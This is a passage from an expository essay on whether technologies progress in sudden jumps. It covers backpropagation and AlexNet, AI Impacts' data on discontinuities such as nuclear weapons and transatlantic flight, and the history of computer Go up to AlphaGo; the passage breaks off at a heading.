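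A middle layer of units removes this limit, but designers then need a way to adjust weights that affect the output only indirectly. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the error at the output, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986. Cardon and colleagues list earlier versions by Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and Yann LeCun in 1985. By Ogburn and Thomas's standard, backpropagation is a multiple invention, and its components were available for 16 years before it became widely known.

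It soon had a practical use. At Bell Labs, LeCun and his colleagues trained a network on 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 a manufacturer put their technology into cheque-reading machines. But between 1995 and 2007 supporters of neural networks had little institutional backing, and conferences rejected their papers. Many specialists preferred support-vector machines, a method guaranteed to find the best solution to its training problem, whereas training a neural network might stop at a solution that was only better than similar ones. When a leading conference rejected the neural-network group's papers again in 2007, its members held their own meeting nearby, where LeCun presented results in which neural networks did better than support-vector machines.

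Large datasets and cheap computing helped supporters of neural networks win over sceptics. In 2009 researchers ran backpropagation on graphics chips and trained a network up to 70 times faster. That year Fei-Fei Li's group released ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Li recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". Hinton and two students used graphics chips to train AlexNet on ImageNet, and it easily won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The "deep" in deep learning refers to the many layers of units in networks like AlexNet.

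More than five years after the AlexNet result was presented, a witness told Cardon and colleagues that LeCun had said at the presentation that the winning models were exactly the same as those he had invented in the 1980s. That remark leaves out a good deal. In a commentary for Communications of the ACM, a vision researcher who had doubted neural networks credits technical innovations as well as large datasets and computing power. The idea was old, but earlier researchers could not have built AlexNet with the data and machines they had.

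The sceptics had some warning. This sceptic recalls telling Hinton that the vision community would want results on the real-world datasets it used. Hinton had already taken neural networks to Microsoft in 2009, where he and two graduate students needed only months to match a speech system that the company had spent more than a decade developing. The 2012 result was a surprise at least partly because sceptics had discounted public results. For the specialists, AlexNet also resembled the breakthroughs that Tushman and Anderson say destroy existing skills. They had spent years writing programs to pick out edges and corners, and the network learned to find such features itself.

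Citations give a different date for the change. Cardon and colleagues compared citations of work on neural networks with citations of symbolic AI, and found that neural networks were clearly ahead by the mid-1990s. Yet a researcher they interviewed remembers the years after 1995 as a "colossal winter" for the field. The search terms may explain part of the conflict, since they would also catch engineering papers that had little to do with the machine-learning conferences. Neural networks could also have moved ahead because symbolic AI was declining after the expert-systems crash. As in the 1970s, a small group's memories differ from what happened across a larger field.

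Case histories can establish who knew about a method, why others rejected it and what was missing. They are much weaker evidence of how often breakthroughs occur, because historians usually choose cases that turned out to matter. In the 1990s, neural networks were one of several approaches to AI, though the line from backpropagation to AlexNet is easy to trace now. A 1996 textbook listed neural networks, symbolic AI and artificial life, which simulated evolving organisms and simple robots, as main approaches to the field. Someone judging by funding would have picked Cyc, an attempt to write everyday knowledge into a computer. It received more than $500 million and 400 researchers from 1983 onwards but did not achieve its founder's vision. To find out whether anyone could reasonably have picked neural networks in advance, a historian would have to compare what was known at the time about all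 these projects, including those that failed.

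## Measured jumps in the records of past technologies

Case histories can't show how often technologies jump, so Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo at AI Impacts looked for jumps in measured records. By their last substantial update, in April 2020, they had examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

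### How the team chose and measured its cases

The team began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. It asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt steps, and offered a reward for historical examples. The magazine Discover put the reward at between $50 and $500. The team then needed historical data for each suggestion it pursued. If someone said that fishing hooks had suddenly become stronger, it might look for data on the hooks' strength, their cost, or the number of fish one hook could catch. Many suggestions went no further because the team found no data. About fifty were still unexamined or unfinished when AI Impacts described its methods.

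The team then calculated discontinuities by the rules described earlier. It counted those of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". When it knew only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, it dated the improvement to 2015.

Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 contained a large one. The team counted 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. The 88 came from 63 events, since one event can break several records. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, meaning that they were clear breaks from an established trend. The ten events in the table caused the 14 discontinuities that were both large and robust.

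| Year | Event | Measure | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | Steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
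| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of weapons | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

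In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that large robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress on average, or 38 percent in trends that had at least one. About one new record in seventy was such a jump, and an average trend had one per thousand years. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She saw no clear sign that they were becoming more frequent, because seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused large or moderate robust discontinuities had happened by 1960.

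The ten events are not all independent, however. Four of them concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern* laid the second telegraph cable. Some of the jumps also depend on a narrow definition. For the first cable, the team measured the time to send a message of 140 characters. That cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

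### Nuclear weapons

Engineers compare explosives by the mass of TNT needed to match one unit of the explosive. Chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale in roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. The first increase is two doublings, or one every 500 years. At that pace, the roughly eleven further doublings to 4,500 would take some 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact values and gives about 7,000 years. A straight line through the same rounded figures would give about three million years, so the precise number means little, but the jump is over 3,000 years on every trend AI Impacts tried.

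Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the jump to a natural gap between the energy densities of chemical and nuclear fuels. A kilogram of TNT stores 4.6 megajoules, while a kilogram of uranium can release about 80 million megajoules in a breeder reactor. In her table of energy sources, the most energy-dense chemical fuel stores 142 megajoules per kilogram and the least energy-dense nuclear fuel stores more than 580,000. A more powerful principle does not always bring a jump, because the first version may use it inefficiently. The first jet cars to beat piston-engined cars, for example, were only a little faster. But a nuclear weapon needs a critical mass of material to sustain its chain reaction, and Grace argues that this ruled out a weak first version.

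A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, whose yield was about 10 tons of TNT. Another reader answered that the weapon was small and still very powerful for its weight. The argument about power per unit of mass therefore still holds, though it remains unclear whether a poor bomb would have been much easier to build first.

By contrast, rough estimates show no sudden gain in explosive power per dollar from the atomic bomb, as Christiano's argument about value for money would predict. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920 and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same explosive energy. Each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is spread over the first nine bombs. The estimates for conventional explosives leave out the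 cost of the rest of the bomb.

### Flight and the range threshold

Between 1841 and 1909, passenger liners improved the speed record for crossing the Atlantic in small steps. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber nonstop across the Atlantic at an average of 106 knots, about four times the liners' record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the past rate.

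The fourfold jump in the Atlantic speed record came from 16 years of improvement in aeroplanes' speed, which entered the record in a single flight once they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed for a non-stop crossing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a substantial discontinuity.

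This mechanism can be written as a formula. Suppose that a newcomer gains *a* knots a year and the established technology gains *b*. They are equally fast when the newcomer still lacks the range to compete, and it gets that range *W* years later. It then leads by *W*(*a* − *b*) knots, so the discontinuity is:

*W* × (*a* ÷ *b* − 1) years

The formula gives about 300 years if aeroplanes gain 5 knots a year, liners gain a quarter of a knot a year, and the wait is 16 years, which are round figures close to the historical ones. The range threshold creates the jump, but the size of the jump depends on how long the wait lasts and how much faster the new technology improves than the old one.

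Ballistic missiles are a stricter case because their range depends on their speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the trajectory that needs the least launch speed to cover a distance *R* has a horizontal speed of √(*gR* ÷ 2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this is about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft to have crossed the Atlantic before 1957 averaged 288 knots in AI Impacts' data, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the record by a huge margin. A discontinuity in a broad record can be predictable from a narrower one. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds separately could have seen this jump coming.

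### The 1987 superconductor

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Researchers discovered the first one, mercury, in 1911, and it superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin. In early 1986 the highest known superconducting temperature was still below 30 kelvin, and many physicists took the leading theory to mean that it could not rise much further. That year a ceramic material reached 35 kelvin, which was 26 years ahead of trend according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. The related compound YBa₂Cu₃O₇ reached 93 kelvin in 1987. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that one-year gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years.

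The second ceramic brought most of the gain in temperature, although the first was more surprising in theory. Anyone who understood the first result in 1986 had reason to expect further gains, because it opened a family of materials to search. By 1993, a related material superconducted above 130 kelvin.

After that, the record at normal pressure did not move for more than thirty years, and materials exceeded it only under high pressure. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reported in March 2026 that a group at the University of Houston had reached 151 kelvin at normal pressure, in a phase that stays stable for at least about three days when held at 77 kelvin. From 1993 to 2026, the normal-pressure record rose by an average of at most 0.6 kelvin a year, not much faster than before 1986. Extrapolating from the rapid gains of the late 1980s would have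 greatly overestimated later progress on this measure.

### Ship size and the choice of curve

For ships, the main uncertainty is the shape of the baseline trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) covers the Royal Navy's largest battleships from 1637 to 1876. If the trend is linear up to 1804 and exponential afterwards, the tonnage record has eleven discontinuities of ten years or more. The largest, at 77 years, is HMS *Warrior* of 1860, one of the first two armour-plated warships with iron hulls. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship of 1858, is 416 years ahead of the same trend.

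A hyperbolic curve removes all eleven. In this model, the inverse cube of tonnage *N* falls steadily to zero:

1 ÷ *N*³ = *k* × (1869 − *t*)

Here *t* is the year and *k* is a positive constant. The predicted tonnage becomes infinite in 1869, and each doubling takes seven eighths of the time left before then. The feedback equation discussed earlier produces the same kind of growth when the power *p* is 4. On this curve the *Great Eastern* is only 11 years ahead of trend.

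That smaller figure isn't strong evidence of steady progress. The curve predicts ships of any size by 1869, so a ship of 1858 could be at most 11 years early, however big it was. That prediction also failed. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere notes that no passenger ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length until 1899. He therefore calls the ship a discontinuity of about 40 years, based on how long the rest of the field took to catch up. Estimates for this one ship are thus about 400, 40 or 11 years, depending on the method.

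Sempere found a similar problem in records for travelling around the world. When Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, he was one year ahead of a linear trend in travel time but 27.5 years ahead of a trend in its logarithm. The data alone were not enough to choose between the two trends in 1961, but the logarithmic trend is more sensible because the linear one would eventually have predicted journeys of less than zero hours.

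### Famous inventions without a clear jump

AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015, although penicillin is widely credited with a steep fall in the disease. Doctors first gave penicillin to a patient in 1941, and factories mass-produced it between 1942 and 1944, but deaths fell fastest slightly before it could have been in broad use. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", worked about as well when patients took it but was very unpleasant, so penicillin's main advantage was that it was much easier to tolerate. The team also looked for a jump in the total burden of treatment, including discomfort, but had only rough, qualitative evidence.

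Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which separated cotton fibres from seeds, may have been 10 to 25 years ahead in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Two obscure machines, from 1747 and 1788, look more than a thousand years ahead on the same measure. Grace suspects they look so far ahead only because the team lacked records of earlier machines, and she doesn't count any of the three jumps as robust. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's machine and continued on the same path afterwards. People kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

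The main change in the record after the invention of the printing press is faster growth in book output. Western Europe's output had been doubling every 104 years, and shortly after the invention it began to double every 43. Books also became much cheaper, but paper had apparently brought a similar fall in price not long before. Other measures rose smoothly throughout, including the energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of communication links, even though optical fibre replaced copper in transatlantic cables during the period.

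An invention can therefore be important without causing a jump in any measure the team could find. It may spread gradually, replace something almost as good, or improve a quality that nobody recorded.

### Which measures jump

AI Impacts, the source of the figures below, sorted its measures by how close they came to the purpose of the activity. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but isn't the whole purpose. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean, comes closer to the purpose. AI Impacts also separates usable products from technical quantities.

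| Kind of measure | Trends | All discontinuities | Average per trend | Large discontinuities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

The gradual view of AI progress predicts roughly this pattern, in which jumps cluster in quantities that developers are not trying hard to improve. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for ways to improve what they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small improvements to find. In Atlantic crossings too, the liners that competed for the speed title improved in small steps, and most of the jumps came in the age of aeroplanes, when airlines and air forces paid less attention to the record.

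The contrast in the table is weaker than it looks. At least half of the 73 discontinuities in product features come from six closely related series, four on the height of buildings and two on the size of warships. The labels also involve judgement. The table has no large jumps in product performance, so the team must have counted the speed of a transatlantic telegram as a feature, although speed was arguably the main reason to send one.

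### Jumps and changes of rate

Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a discontinuity. The air speed record, for example, rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. After that, the record rose by an average of 129 miles an hour each year. If this pattern holds generally, a discontinuity is a warning that more fast progress may follow.

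Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. It is probably due partly to the team's rule of waiting for two fast records before adopting a new rate, because this rule can count the start of a lasting speed-up as a discontinuity. The new rate may also be short-lived. After the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders raised the height record to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Progress in superconductors at normal pressure stalled after seven years.

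Land speed records show that the rate of progress can change without a discontinuity. The yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, but the new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the average trend across all records. Measured against several shorter trends instead, the same history contains four discontinuities, the largest 25 years ahead of trend.

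### Predictable cost curves

Economists and physicists who study the cost of technologies usually find much smoother records. Nagy, Farmer, Bui and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected data on the cost and production of 62 technologies. They tested six formulas by fitting them to the early part of each record and predicting the rest. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total past production doubles, predicted best. A general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production tended to grow exponentially.

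Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, used 53 technologies to estimate how far such forecasts go wrong. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. If a forecaster estimates the constant from *m* past yearly changes, the average squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is:

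*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from errors in the estimated trend. Suppose costs fall by 10 percent a year, *K* is 0.1 and the forecaster estimates the trend from ten past changes. The typical error is then about one year of progress for a forecast one year ahead, and a little over four years for a forecast ten years ahead. A ten-year discontinuity between one year and the next would be about ten times the typical error of a one-year forecast.

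These results are compatible with AI Impacts' findings. Costs are close to what buyers care about, whereas many of AI Impacts' measures are single features. Differences between the samples also exaggerate the contrast, because a cost series normally follows one technology that sold for many years and can miss when another technology takes over. The largest jumps in AI Impacts' records often came from such replacements, as when the telegraph overtook the mail ship.

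### How far the count can be trusted

The team looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. It found a large robust jump in 32 percent of the trends it studied, but that share cannot be applied to all technologies. Missing data could make the frequencies too high or too low, because a gap in the records can make steady progress look sudden, while a short record may leave out jumps that happened earlier or later.

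Curve-fitting may have added more discontinuities. All ten trends that seemed linear at some times and exponential at others had discontinuities, while trends that kept one shape were about half as likely to have any. Grace made the final judgement about which discontinuities were robust, and she expected many small errors to remain. She would not have been surprised if further work changed one or two of the ten events, but a change to more than three would have surprised her.

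To get a less biased sample, Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for jumps. He judged them mostly by reading their Wikipedia entries. Nineteen seemed to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. He called the discontinuity big in 12 cases, or 24 percent of the 50. He assumed that closer study would confirm a third of those 12 as large and robust, which gave four in 50, and he rounded this to about 10 percent.

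He also estimated that the first big jump in 11 technologies came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it began earlier. That suggests a chance of about 1 percent a year for a technology that ever has such a jump, and about 0.1 percent a year for technologies in general. For AI he guessed a 30 percent chance of a large robust discontinuity, but he said he had not reached this number in a principled way.

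Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his ratings are looser. He rated aviation "Big" because the Wright brothers made it possible to fly at all, while AI Impacts looked at air speed records from 1903 onwards and found only the 1956 discontinuity. He also counted radar because it developed so fast, though it improved through several versions during the Second World War. AI Impacts might have called that a change of rate.

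A member of the AI Impacts project compared the two lists and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three, all large and robust. The AI Impacts member worried that broad fields such as robotics contain so many separate technologies that at least one has probably jumped. Sempere checked and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of both broad and narrow fields. With only 50 technologies, that comparison can't rule out a moderate difference.

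Another reader doubted that even a huge secret AI project would meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. In 2020, he imagined a government spending $1 trillion on one, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That is 10,000 times as much, but at the rate compute use in the largest AI projects had recently been growing, the gap represented less than four years of progress.

AI Impacts completed only two AI cases, chess and image recognition, both described earlier. It did not complete one for Go, although it had once called progress by Go programs, adjusted for the hardware they used, a particularly important case to check.

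## Go as a test of artificial intelligence before 2015

Go, the board game whose case AI Impacts left unfinished, has a detailed public record. People have played leading programs at public events since the 1980s, and the game's handicap system lets observers convert each result into a rough grade of the program's strength.

### Games as model problems

In 1965, the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for chess, and he called the game the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use as a simple model of more complex organisms. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how the comparison became part of the field's lore. Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming chess, had written in 1950 that the game was attractive because it has sharply defined moves and a clear goal,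 and is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Chess also had written records of past games and numerical ratings, so chess programmers could demonstrate progress in a way that researchers working on language could not. The Computer History Museum also attributes the interest in chess to the philosophical view, held by the founders of AI, that logic is the basis of intelligence.

One of those founders, John McCarthy, complained in a draft paper that chess programming had become a sport and a business (McCarthy, 1989). IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by evaluating 200 million positions a second. A month later, *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if everyone had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910. McCarthy wanted programs to do what people do, such as dismissing most moves without examining them, or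 dividing the board into regions and analysing each one separately. Chess programmers had largely stopped having programs dismiss moves unexamined around 1969, because examining every move worked better.

Ensmenger blames the minimax algorithm, more than chess itself, for drawing effort away from more productive research and yielding little theory. A minimax program builds a tree of possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and works backwards, assuming that White will always choose the highest score and Black the lowest. Faster computers can search deeper, so these programs improved with every generation of hardware. After one of them won the first championships of the Association for Computing Machinery in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the alternatives. Whether this held back research is hard to test, because nobody knows what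 the same people would otherwise have found. But the link to hardware does help explain why chess ratings rose so steadily. After 1997, some researchers hoped that Go would be a better model problem because minimax did not work on it.

### The rules and the difficulty

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty intersection next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Each player scores a point for every empty intersection they control and for every stone they have captured, and White receives a bonus, called komi, for moving second. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places several stones before White's first move. Amateur grades rise from high kyu numbers to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, and professionals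 have a separate dan scale.

A player has about 250 legal moves a turn in Go and about 35 in chess, according to WIRED's *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can’t Win*. A computer that could examine every line of play ten moves deep in chess could therefore look only six or seven moves ahead in Go. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a survey of the programs that later overcame part of this problem, puts the averages at 200 and 37.

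The other obstacle is scoring an unfinished position. A chess program can get a useful estimate by adding up the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 point and a queen worth 9. Go stones are all alike, and a player who is behind in territory may have a stronger position whose benefit appears a hundred moves later. According to the survey, the best scoring formulas judged positions at a beginner's level. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, gives a reason to think scoring was the bigger problem. On a small 9×9 board, Go has fewer possible positions than chess and about as many legal moves a turn, yet chess methods failed to produce a program stronger than experienced players.

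### Hand-written knowledge and the Ing prize

By 1962, only two people had published Go programs, and neither had tested one against a human. In 1968 Alfred Zobrist wrote the first program that could beat an absolute beginner, according to WIRED. Most early Go programmers were amateurs who coded their knowledge of the game by hand, such as rules for recognising shapes and judging whether a group would survive. From about 1990, more programmers worked on Go full time.

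The Ing Foundation in Taiwan ran a yearly tournament for Go programs from 1985 to 2000. The winning program could also earn prizes by beating trainee professionals, who were usually in their early teens and about as strong as a 6-dan amateur. Each prize required a win with a smaller handicap than the last, and the final prize was 40 million Taiwanese dollars, well over a million US dollars, for winning four of seven games with no handicap. Nick Wedd's website, computer-go.info, lists the results. A program called Goliath won with a handicap of 17 stones in 1991, and HandTalk won with 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and with 11 in 1997. The next prize required a win with nine stones. Three programs played a total of nine games for it between 1998 and 2000 and lost them all.

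### Monte Carlo tree search

The next major advance avoided the need to score unfinished positions. A program can instead play many random games from a position to the end, where counting points is easy, and average the results. Researchers had tried this in Go by 1993. In 2006 Coulom combined it with a search tree in his program Crazy Stone, which played on the 9×9 board. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps until time runs out:

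1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the tree it has built so far, usually choosing moves that have done well.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. Simulated play: from there it plays fast, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. Updating: it adds the result to the record of every position it passed through in the tree.

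The tree grows deepest along the most promising lines, and the program then plays the move it has tried most often or the one with the best record. Randomness helps because a fixed way of playing would repeat the same mistakes in every simulation. Randomness also favours positions from which many different continuations win, which is useful against imperfect opponents.

The selection step involves a dilemma, since a good move may look bad after a few unlucky simulations. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, addressed this with a variant called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds on trees". It gives each move the score

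*w* ÷ *n* + *c* × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of simulations that tried the move, *w* is how many of them it won, *N* is the number of simulations from that position, and *c* is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is the win rate, and the second is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried. In this invented example, *c* is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations.

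| Move | Simulations | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Y | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Z | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries Z next, although it has the lowest win rate. If Z keeps winning two games in five, its score drops below Y's after ten more simulations and the program turns to Y. With enough time and a large enough *c*, UCT will find the best move, but that may take far longer than any real game allows. MoGo, another early Monte Carlo program, performed best with *c* set to zero. It rated each move using simulations in which the move came later as well as those in which it came next, so it had evidence even about moves it had rarely tried. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) reports that MoGo became the first program to reach dan level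 on the 9×9 board.

The new method did not outperform the old ones at first. Crazy Stone won an online tournament against eight other programs, but Coulom thought luck was probably one of the main reasons. In 100-game matches against GNU Go, an established program, Crazy Stone won 25 percent of games with 4 minutes of thinking time, 32 percent with 8 minutes and 36 percent with 16. Quadrupling the time added about 90 Elo points, though chance could account for a good part of that in matches of this length. Coulom doubted that searching the whole board this way was reasonable on the full 19×19 grid. Within two years, programs using Monte Carlo tree search were beating professionals on that grid with the help of large handicaps. Researchers also adapted the method to scheduling, language processing and other games, so Go proved more useful as a model problem than chess had been in Ensmenger's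 account.

### The record of matches against people

To show how strength changed over time, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts handicaps into grades. Wedd assumes that one amateur grade equals one handicap stone at every level, and that a handicap of *n* stones is really worth *n* − ½. The grade at which a program would have had an even chance is then:

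program's grade = human's grade − (*n* − ½)

On this scale, 1 dan counts as 1, 1 kyu as 0, 2 kyu as −1, and so on. A professional 1 dan counts as 6⅓ amateur dan, and each further professional grade adds a third of a stone, so a 9-dan professional counts as 9. For example, when MoGo beat the 8-dan professional Kim Myungwan with a nine-stone handicap in August 2008, Kim counted as 8⅔ and the handicap as 8½. Subtracting the handicap from Kim's rank gives about 0.2 for MoGo, which is close to 1 kyu.

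A single game sets only a loose limit on a program's strength. A program that wins is probably not much weaker than the calculated grade, and one that loses is probably not much stronger. Wedd's graph therefore shades the grades that each result makes unlikely, starting one stone beyond the calculated grade. The table applies his formula to some of the main results.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Program's wins–losses | Grade for an even chance |
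|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | Three young 5-dan amateurs | 17 | 3–0 | 12–13 kyu |
| 1995 | HandTalk | Three youth champions, about 6 dan | 13 | 2–1 | 7–8 kyu |
| 1997 | HandTalk | Three trainees, about 6 dan | 11 | 2–1 | 5–6 kyu |
| 1998–2000 | Three programs | Trainees, about 6 dan | 9 | 0–9 | 3–4 kyu |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim, 8-dan professional | 9 | 1–0 | 1 kyu |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan professional | 7 | 1–0 | 1 dan |
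| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4-dan professional | 6 | 1–0 | 2 dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan professional | 4 | 1–0 | 5–6 dan |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9-dan professional | 4 | 1–0 | 5–6 dan |

The wins over professionals are single games, and the same programs also lost many games. In February 2009, MoGo won one of four games against a 9-dan professional with a seven-stone handicap. Wedd also warns that the human ranks come from different national and online systems, that some of the programs may have been a grade or so weaker than the best of their day, and that their hardware ranged from laptops to supercomputers.

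Practice against a particular program can distort the results even more. In July 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, beat HandTalk while giving it 17 stones. By Wedd's formula, HandTalk was no better than about 21 kyu, some 16 grades below the level its 1997 win had suggested. Gailly used the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but he had also played it many times to learn its faults. Monte Carlo programs are harder to exploit because their random element makes their mistakes less predictable. The older programs' results against newcomers probably overstate how well they would have done against people who knew them.

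### Was 2006 a change of rate?

Ranks on KGS, an online Go server, are a useful check because they come from even games against ranked players. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* gives 6 kyu for the strongest programs before Monte Carlo methods and 4 dan for Zen a few years after 2006, a gain of nine grades. HandTalk was already close to 6 kyu in 1997, which suggests that programs hardly improved between then and the arrival of Monte Carlo methods. The match record is too sparse to confirm this, and the few full-board games it lists between 2001 and 2005 were wins with handicaps too large to reveal small improvements.

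Wedd also writes that extra processing power did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Chess programs could use it to search deeper, but Go programs couldn't use it effectively. After UCT they could, because different processors can run simulations at the same time. This isn't perfectly efficient, since simulations that run together can't use one another's results. Hardware also doesn't fully explain the programs' improvement. MoGo was running on a supercomputer when it beat Kim, but four weeks later Crazy Stone reached about the same grade on an eight-core machine by beating Aoba with an eight-stone handicap.

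Progress seems to have sped up from 2006, compared with the years just before. By the grades in the table, programs gained about 0.4 grades a year between HandTalk's win in 1997 and MoGo's in August 2008, then about 1.5 a year until March 2012. But they had also gained about 1.2 a year from 1991 to 1997, and at that rate the best program would have been around 8 dan by August 2008, eight grades above MoGo. Monte Carlo tree search therefore restored fast progress after a stall, but it was not a discontinuity relative to the trend of the 1990s. It would look like one if the baseline were the stall alone. If programs had been gaining a tenth of a grade a year, MoGo's five-grade lead over the older programs would have put it about fifty years ahead.

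There is little sign of a sudden jump in playing strength in 2006 itself, because the first version of Crazy Stone was weaker than GNU Go. The faster rate of improvement did not last either, and the handicap needed against top professionals hardly changed in the three years to March 2015. In 2013, Crazy Stone beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap, while Zen lost to him with the same handicap. CWI's *Densei matches* also lists these results. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud wrote in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (2013) that programs were still far weaker than the best players, though the gap was much smaller than before. In March 2015, a 9-dan professional beat Crazy Stone when it received three stones but lost to another program that received four.

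Late in 2014, programmers began using deep convolutional neural networks to predict a strong player's next move. These networks apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole board. MoGo had already estimated which moves were plausible by counting how often experts had played at the centre of a given local pattern. A neural network could learn its own patterns and combine them over a much larger area, so it could better guide which moves the tree search examined first.

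## How large a jump AlphaGo was

AlphaGo is a Go program that DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, began developing in 2014. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player on the full board without a handicap. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called this a "large, sudden jump in strength". In his March 2016 essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Miles Brundage quotes Diamond but argues that the jump was smaller than it looked.

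### How the program worked

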